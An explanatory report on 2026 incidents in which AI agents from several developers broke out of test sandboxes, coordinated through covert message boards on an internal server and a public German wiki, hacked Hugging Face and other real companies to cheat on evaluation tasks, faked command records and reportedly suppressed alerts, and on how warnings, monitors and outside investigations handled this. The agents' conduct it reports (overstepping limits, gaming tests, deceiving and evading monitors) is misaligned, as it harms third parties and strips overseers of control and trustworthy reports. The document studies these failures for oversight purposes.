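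Sharing full transcripts is risky because a model's written reasoning, which is some of the best evidence of what it is trying to do, is also good material for distillation, or training another model to imitate it. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how little reasoning a rival might need to copy. An openly available model trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model beat an early version of o1 on some competition mathematics. An archive open to the whole company is therefore worth stealing, though a reviewer who passes on five transcripts of a model cheating gives away very little.

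Explaining a failure can also reveal how the company trained the model. A warning that a model deceives its testers is more useful if it includes the training change that seems to have caused the deception, but that change may be what the company wants to hide. In this case, the small review team from the worked model could see the details, while other teams would receive a description of the behaviour and how to look for it. This would resemble INPO's practice of removing a plant's name before sharing a lesson. It would also have the fault Feynman found in the colonel's plan for Oak Ridge, since people who do not know the cause may fail to recognise the same problem in another form.

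Someone also has to decide what counts as safety information, and employees need to know this before they speak. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He told Patel in an interview that the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a passage about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Whoever is right, an employee who heard the story would have a reason not to raise a safety concern outside the company.

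Automated monitoring can avoid part of the problem, because software can read transcripts from every project without any more employees seeing them. OpenAI said it had introduced "universal monitoring for risky actions and misalignment" wherever its Astra model works as an agent, including in training and evaluation, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. It was also tightening security around its more capable models at the time, so it evidently thinks it can do both. But a person still has to receive the monitor's alerts, and if the clearance rules send them only to the project's own manager, that manager can dismiss them without consulting anyone.

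## Missed warnings inside OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the date of each sign and describes how staff responded. The company has not explained why the people who saw the first two signs did not tell the leaders in charge of security incidents.

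The agents were AI models working on long tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI blocked many of the agents from the internet and meant most of them to work alone. They sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal package server. Many of the agents shared one login for this server, and they could see traces of each other's activity there.

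### A message board on a software server

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not download. It left a note on Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents relying partly on information from the board had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access.

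Around that date, "an internal team" at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told. Agents were still using the board at the end of June.

The delay also allowed training to continue on a model that OpenAI intended only for its own research. Agents running on this model later led the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that agents had shared data through unauthorised channels much more often as training went on. Training rewarded this behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. OpenAI thinks this probably helped the model arrive at the same idea in July. If OpenAI had halted the training in May, the model might never have learned this behaviour.

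### The June alert and the July repair

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The next day a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary.

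This decision is harder to understand than the silence in May, because the responders had already connected several clues. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the responders may have taken the hacking as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI has not published their reasoning, and it is unclear whether they knew that the agents had taken over the server the day before.

The agents kept their administrator access for another week, until their activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other evidence of a takeover. They took the server offline, blocked the flaw that the agents had used to become administrators, and stopped giving new research runs the shared login. They also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations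 on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The technical report states that the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time.

An earlier Fortune article, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), gives a different impression. Based on a talk by OpenAI executives, it describes an attempt to curtail the agents' messaging that did not entirely succeed. But WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The repairs fit Stuckey's account better. They dealt with logins and one flaw but left the agents able to create folders on the server, and the agents soon used folder names to carry messages. Someone who knew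 about the first board would probably have checked for this.

### The attack

By 8 July agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

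Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but wrongly believed the scoring software would check their method. Researchers at METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, took passwords and keys, and copied private code and data.

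This was an alignment failure. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Some agents declined to take part, and one of them called the others' actions "clearly unethical". But the refusals OpenAI quotes appear only in the agents' reasoning or on the message board, where no staff were looking.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory, and responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later.

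OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its records. The link was clear once the companies compared their findings, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

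### Where each warning stopped

| Date | Observing | Joining | Escalating | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw the board and forbidden internet access | No known link to earlier signs | Incident-response leaders did not learn of the board | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders connected the scan, the evaluation and the board | The leaders still did not know of the board in July | On-call staff let the evaluation run |
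| 5–6 July | Responders found that someone had taken over the server | The leaders did not connect the takeover with the board | News of the takeover reached them, but news of the board did not | Staff repaired the server, and evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed the new board or the attack | | | |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Executives received regular reports | Staff stopped the evaluation |

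People observed the danger in May and June, but their knowledge did not spread widely enough. As a result, the leaders investigating a takeover on 5 July did not connect the clues, because they lacked a fact that on-call responders had established eight days earlier. Both groups dealt with security incidents, so a rule separating projects is a possible but seemingly unlikely reason for the gap.

### Why the warnings stalled

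In its technical report, OpenAI does not blame need-to-know rules for the missed warnings, and it describes no case of someone asking for a transcript and being refused. Secrecy may still have contributed, since OpenAI had used project clearances before and only a small number of its staff used the model that led the attack. An on-call engineer who had never worked with that model might well have underestimated it. But the June responders could see enough to identify both the evaluation and the board. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, joined the attack too, so restrictions on the internal model cannot account for all of it.

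OpenAI's monitoring had a serious gap. The company already had software that read its models' written reasoning and looked for misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that customers' models have, so that it could measure the most its models could do. Reading an agent's transcript would not have spoiled that measurement the way blocking its actions would have, and OpenAI has not given a clear reason for leaving the monitors off. They were also off for evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol, which again suggests that the secrecy of one model was not the cause.

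OpenAI's own account best supports the explanation that nobody had settled what to do when a model behaved strangely. The company acknowledges that it responded poorly to early signs of misalignment and did not escalate them well. It had a plan for safety incidents, but it began adding a specific procedure for misaligned models only after the attack. It also writes that misaligned behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

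A researcher could have seen the notes on the message board as one more case of a model cheating on its task, and a security engineer could have seen them as a sign of a badly configured server. Each would have been partly right and could have assumed that the rest was someone else's job. Bert Dunn's warning about the emergency pumps stalled at Babcock & Wilcox for much the same reason.

Familiarity with cheating may have made matters worse. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem that it works on constantly, and most of the cheating it sees is harmless, such as looking up an answer on a public website. People who deal with this every week may stop asking whether a new case is different, much as NASA's engineers came to accept O-ring damage. There is no direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI, but it would explain why staff who found a secret message board let the agents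 continue.

The number of runs only partly explains the missed warnings. No human team could have followed tens of thousands of agents in July by reading their transcripts. Even with about 1,300 transcripts, researchers at METR and Redwood had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable, because each transcript was so long. But people did find the board in May and June, and the number of other transcripts did not prevent them from telling others about it.

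OpenAI does not mention pressure to release products as a cause. That claim comes mainly from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". WIRED has reported that the incident led OpenAI to re-examine its safety culture. This is compatible with the allegation but does not show that anybody ignored a warning to meet a deadline. The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July, a day after the rebuilt server came online, could equally reflect haste or a sincere belief that the repair had worked.

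On this evidence, the case does not meet the test for blaming secrecy, because nobody has identified a rule without which the June finding would have reached the leaders who needed it in July. The failure looks more like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. This judgment is less certain than the one about Challenger, because Vaughan had NASA's internal documents, while the account of what happened at OpenAI that summer comes mostly from the company itself.

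### The new escalation rules

OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the more capable Astra class, it requires them whenever a model uses tools. When a monitor detects something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

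These rules reverse the burden of proof. In June someone had to make the case for stopping the evaluation, and the on-call staff were not persuaded. Under the new rules, the staff would have to rule out danger to let it continue, at least if the system classed the alert as severe. The time limit could matter too. On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them, and responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. A pause within the first hour would probably have prevented that theft.

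The company is also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate. Its list includes attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board would now qualify. The procedure applies to what employees notice as well as to automated alerts, which matters because an internal team saw the board in May. OpenAI will specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the right to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The rule on restarts addresses the decision to resume on 7 July, when the people responsible for the response did not know that agents had been communicating.

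OpenAI estimates that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server about two and a half days after the new message board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July. That left plenty of time for a monitor to find an agent describing its plans. OpenAI also found that the monitors were very good at flagging this kind of activity in old transcripts.

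The estimate still deserves some caution, because OpenAI tuned the monitors for its review of past transcripts to catch the kinds of behaviour it already knew had occurred. If the current system has the same tuning, the estimate is better evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat of this attack than that it would catch something new. Paging responders also does not guarantee that the evaluation will stop. In June, human responders received an alert and investigated it correctly, but the evaluation continued.

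False alarms could also lead to weaker monitoring. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand (an invented figure). An evaluation with 20,000 agents would then produce about 20 false alarms, and if each took half an hour to rule out, staff would spend ten hours on them. They would have to pause the run whenever they could not be certain an alarm was false. Researchers waiting for results would have a good reason to ask for a less sensitive monitor, which might miss more real failures. The severity levels should help, since only the worst alerts page anyone at night, but someone has to set those levels before knowing what the next failure will look like.

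Agents may also learn to mislead whatever reads their transcripts. METR and Redwood's researchers found that agents had developed a way to run one command while appearing to have run another. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the records its monitors see, and that the agents described their deception openly in their reasoning. That is reassuring as long as models keep writing down what they are doing. But according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

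Some of OpenAI's other changes make a similar attack less likely even if the next warning again fails to reach the right person. The company has tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and is training its models to stop and ask when a task appears impossible. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

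### The lawsuit and the unanswered questions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators full details. If that is accurate, OpenAI was still withholding details from the government after it had published its account of the attack. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up its profits from them and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Boone and Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

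OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. A spokesperson told reporters that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and new safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, however, its own monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and the company learned how far the agents had gone through contact with Hugging Face the next day.

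Outside reviews have so far focused on what the agents did. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI responded. In September, researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction of the agents' activity, including nearly a million shortened web links the agents created for the attack, according to the AI Incident Database. WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the board had apparently not told Stuckey and other security leaders. A spokesperson repeated that some early signals could have led to an earlier response and said the company was still working on the matter.

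The lawsuit may produce a better answer. Attorneys general from 15 states had already asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the attack, and California can now ask the court for internal messages from May and June. Those messages could show whom the first team told, what the on-call staff thought they were seeing on 27 June, and whether anyone kept quiet because a colleague lacked clearance.

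## What one disclosure led other developers to find

OpenAI's first announcement about the Hugging Face attack, on 21 July 2026, was short, but it prompted Anthropic to begin checking on 23 July whether its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day Anthropic had identified break-ins at three organisations, the earliest from April. OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins by their models. The episode is a rough natural experiment in what developers find when a rival describes a failure.

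### Anthropic's search

The break-ins all took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to hack into a target machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, which builds and runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, had built the exercises. Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this access to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew about it until Anthropic's search.

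Three versions of Claude were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It attacked that company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal-only research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the exercise.

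These break-ins might have stayed unknown without the search. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Reading transcripts at random would hardly have helped, since the three incidents occupied only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Someone would have had to read about 15,000 transcripts for an even chance of finding one of the six. OpenAI's announcement made the task easier because Anthropic then knew to look for internet contact from a test that should have been sealed off.

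In its first search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. The set included a fourth break-in, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for traces such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports in its 9 September reassessment that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

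Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement, but it discovered the gap in its first search while preparing to show its records to outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few companies could repeat the larger search that followed, and that even Anthropic did not find a January break-in until August.

### A revised diagnosis

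On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

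By 9 September the company regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote, and it had tested those claims. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but about as likely to keep attacking. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

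In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the history of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that during the incident the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found that the model was reckless, meaning it kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

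Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. When they reran the research model, it mostly kept attacking, so its earlier decision to stop, one of Anthropic's main reasons for optimism in July, may have been luck.

These were alignment failures, although Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. A rival that read only the July report would check its network connections. After reading the September report, it would also test whether its models ignore signs that they are harming real people. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Those figures may not carry over to real systems,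 because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The reassessment also suggests why the July search worked. Anthropic had since built monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Contact with the internet leaves traces regardless of what the model believes. A warning that describes these traces may be more useful to another company than one about the model's motives, and the traces are also easier to establish quickly.

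Anthropic blames the mistaken diagnosis partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It published six days after finding them, and the better explanation took another six weeks. Fast disclosure was probably still better for other developers, since they could act on the news of an open connection without knowing why Claude had used it as it did. But people who never read the second explanation may still believe the first.

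### Irregular and its clients

Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on Monday 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website during its tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. OpenAI's own earlier announcement had started the series of events that led to this discovery.

Irregular had other clients with the same problem. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of labs at four.

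| Developer | How it learned of the break-ins | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own transcripts on 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Apparently from Irregular in late July | 6 August, after a press report |
| Google | Apparently from Irregular in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

The press report about Meta came from The Information. Mann wrote in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident the same day and said it was investigating. CTV News reported that Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

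Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It found login details for two of them in public software repositories and guessed passwords for the third until one worked. Google knew by the end of July but did not think the break-ins required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, explained the decision not to disclose by saying that "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Gemini had reportedly stopped once it detected that it was in the wrong systems, and had taken no data. Adkins also said that her team had contacted the affected organisations.

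Google's reason is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, and only the reruns showed that it usually would not have. A model that guesses passwords until it gets in has also entered someone's system without permission. Still, the delay probably put no one in much danger, because Irregular had told the relevant developers about the fault and fixed it. But until September, the public did not have an accurate idea of how many companies' models had done this.

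OpenAI's July announcement seems to have reached Meta and Google mainly through Anthropic and then Irregular, which had both companies as clients. Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to review their own records, but there is no public sign that this led either company to find its break-ins.

Irregular was well placed to notice the pattern because, like INPO, it saw results from several competing companies. At least two of them had suffered break-ins by the end of May. Confidentiality could have stopped Irregular from warning one client about another's problems. On the available evidence it did not, because Irregular knew of no problems to pass on before Anthropic called, and it told OpenAI within two days of the call.

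Irregular missed the incidents for more ordinary reasons. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted in mid-August, reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Clients typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours. Monitoring software helped little because most of what a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular normally checked that its fictional company names did not belong to anyone, but it overlooked a little-known website.

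The open connection resulted from the kind of divided knowledge Vaughan describes. Sabin reports that a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on test procedures, and that such evaluations typically had internet access. Anthropic, meanwhile, was telling Claude that it had no internet access. Someone who compared Anthropic's instructions with Irregular's network settings could have spotted the contradiction, and no secrecy rule is known to have prevented the comparison. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

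Confidentiality affected what Irregular told the public. The company wrote that it had timed its August account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but it did not name them. Google did not comment until a month later, so readers would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved. Irregular also traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This fits the attack by Opus 4.7, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, which suggests a wider fault.

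Irregular now wants clearer arrangements for sharing information between organisations, including a pre-agreed framework for handing over evidence such as transcripts. That may mean the lack of such a framework slowed its investigation, although the company gives no example.

### The German wiki

While Anthropic was searching its records, OpenAI knew, or was about to learn, of another incident that it did not announce. In May, its agents had started using DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, swapping advice on cheating in evaluations, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a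 backup page.

The moderators could see the edits but may not have known what was behind them, even though about half the accounts had names that alluded to OpenAI. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, worked it out. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* recounts how they found the pages in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. Without access to OpenAI's systems, they relied on the account names, the agents' behaviour and server logs that linked much of the traffic to a Microsoft cloud service OpenAI uses.

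An earlier disclosure may also have helped Von Arx and Byrd. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers described the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported the next day. By late August, anyone looking for stray agents therefore had reason to check for places where agents left each other notes. It is not known whether Von Arx and Byrd got the idea from this disclosure.

Reuters published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI then confirmed the incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Its public statement did not include the date it learned of the wiki. Nightingale found that the edits stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut it down.

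OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence. It regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and it argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. It promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misalignment found in training, evaluation or use. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

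The two cases are similar, since a rival that knew about the board on Artifactory already knew that agents might pass each other notes. But if people had known about the wiki, they would have looked in other places. Owners of quiet public websites could have checked their recent edits. Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity evaluations, the setting of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic might have widened it sooner if it had known that agents were also using an ordinary website. Judging by the later scan of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic would have found nothing else as serious as its four break-ins, so OpenAI's silence probably did it little harm. The harm to website owners is harder to estimate. Researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites, according to The Next Web.

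The lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse, because Anthropic had none either and published its first three cases within a week. If the employees' account is accurate, OpenAI deliberately kept the wiki from outsiders, whereas no one has established intent behind the missed warnings inside the company. OpenAI had already caught the failure, but its secrecy delayed everyone else's discovery of it by some weeks.

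### Content or publicity

Break-ins had been happening in Irregular's tests since January, but neither Irregular nor any of the four developers is known to have noticed one before OpenAI's July announcement. Anthropic then found three within a day of starting to look, and it says the announcement was why it looked. This is the best evidence that the announcement made a difference. The announcement contained no model weights or training methods, which supports the idea that a developer can share a warning sign without revealing the secrets a thief would want.

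It is less clear which part of the announcement helped Anthropic find its own problem. OpenAI's agents had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude used a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic found a different failure from the one OpenAI had described, but it left a similar trace. A developer whose models were misbehaving without going online, for example by sabotaging code inside the company, could have run the same search and missed the problem.

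The attention surrounding the announcement may have mattered as much as its contents. An attack on a well-known company was in the news, and any developer could see that it might face the same questions. If OpenAI had sent Anthropic the same facts in a private memo, busy staff might have put it aside, as managers at Babcock & Wilcox did with a memo from Bert Dunn. Irregular's private warnings are mixed evidence. They were enough to inform its clients within days, and OpenAI published soon afterwards, but Meta and Google said nothing in public until reporters had the story.

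There is also no comparison group, because nobody knows which other developers searched their records after 21 July and found nothing, or which never searched. The four developers' break-ins in Irregular's tests had a common source, so they are closer to one discovery than to four separate ones.

The closest comparison available comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers in an evaluation that had begun three days earlier. Staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. They later identified 19 cases in which models had gone beyond the permitted limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The monitoring caught the problem within days, without a rival's description of what to search for. AISI's staff may have been more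 watchful than usual a week after the Hugging Face news, but the alert came from the monitoring. If Irregular's tests had been monitored as well in January, Anthropic might not have needed OpenAI's announcement to find its first break-in.

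## How much outside investigators are allowed to see

The AI Security Institute did not depend on Anthropic to notice that something had gone wrong in its tests, and it could work out what had happened because it ran the tests and kept the records. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure its capabilities.

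It did depend on Anthropic for the model. After that summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and asked testers to commit to precautions such as sealed test computers and live monitoring. The pause was sensible, since Claude's break-ins had happened in an outside company's test environment. It also shows that a developer can stop outside testing of an unreleased model when it wants to.

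Outside testers see only how a model behaves in their own tests, so they need structured access to learn how it behaves inside the company that built it. In 2026, METR got this access on three very different sets of terms.

### Four companies at once

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited written reasoning. They also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it hard to shut down.

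METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, faked results and tried to hide what they had done. The incidents came from public documents, METR's own tests and private reports by the companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents did something egregious to gain long-term power. The attack on Hugging Face two months later fits this pattern, because the agents were mainly trying to get a passing score on tasks that may have had no solution.

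The figure of 44 doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR could count only what somebody had noticed. Anthropic found three of Claude's four known break-ins in July, but it missed the earliest, from January, until a later check in August. That break-in happened before METR's assessment began, but Anthropic could not have told METR about it in March because the company didn't yet know about it.

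Each company could redact or anonymise any confidential information about itself. Until it approved the release of its information, it could also drop out without METR telling the public. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike with some of METR's earlier evaluations. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected the work. It set a high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more informative about the industry as a whole than about any one developer.

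### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. After METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and later about what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back for two more two-day visits in August.

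The extra days changed the findings. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The agents often used the word "PHASEONE", and the investigators thought it referred to a stage in a project. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much larger set of transcripts, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. It usually meant one agent, which had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, they would probably have left without understanding which agent was organising much of the work.

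They could also check whether OpenAI had left much out. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had supplied both sets of records, but to hide an agent from this check it would have had to remove both the agent's messages and its transcript.

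The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. But the answer also moves some of the blame from OpenAI's model to the test.

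OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs was also out of scope. As a result, the investigators did not check what matters most for deciding whether secrecy was to blame, which is OpenAI's account of why staff who saw the message board in May and June failed to stop it.

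Even within these limits they had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, and at 250 words a minute a person would need

1,500,000 ÷ 250 = 6,000 minutes,

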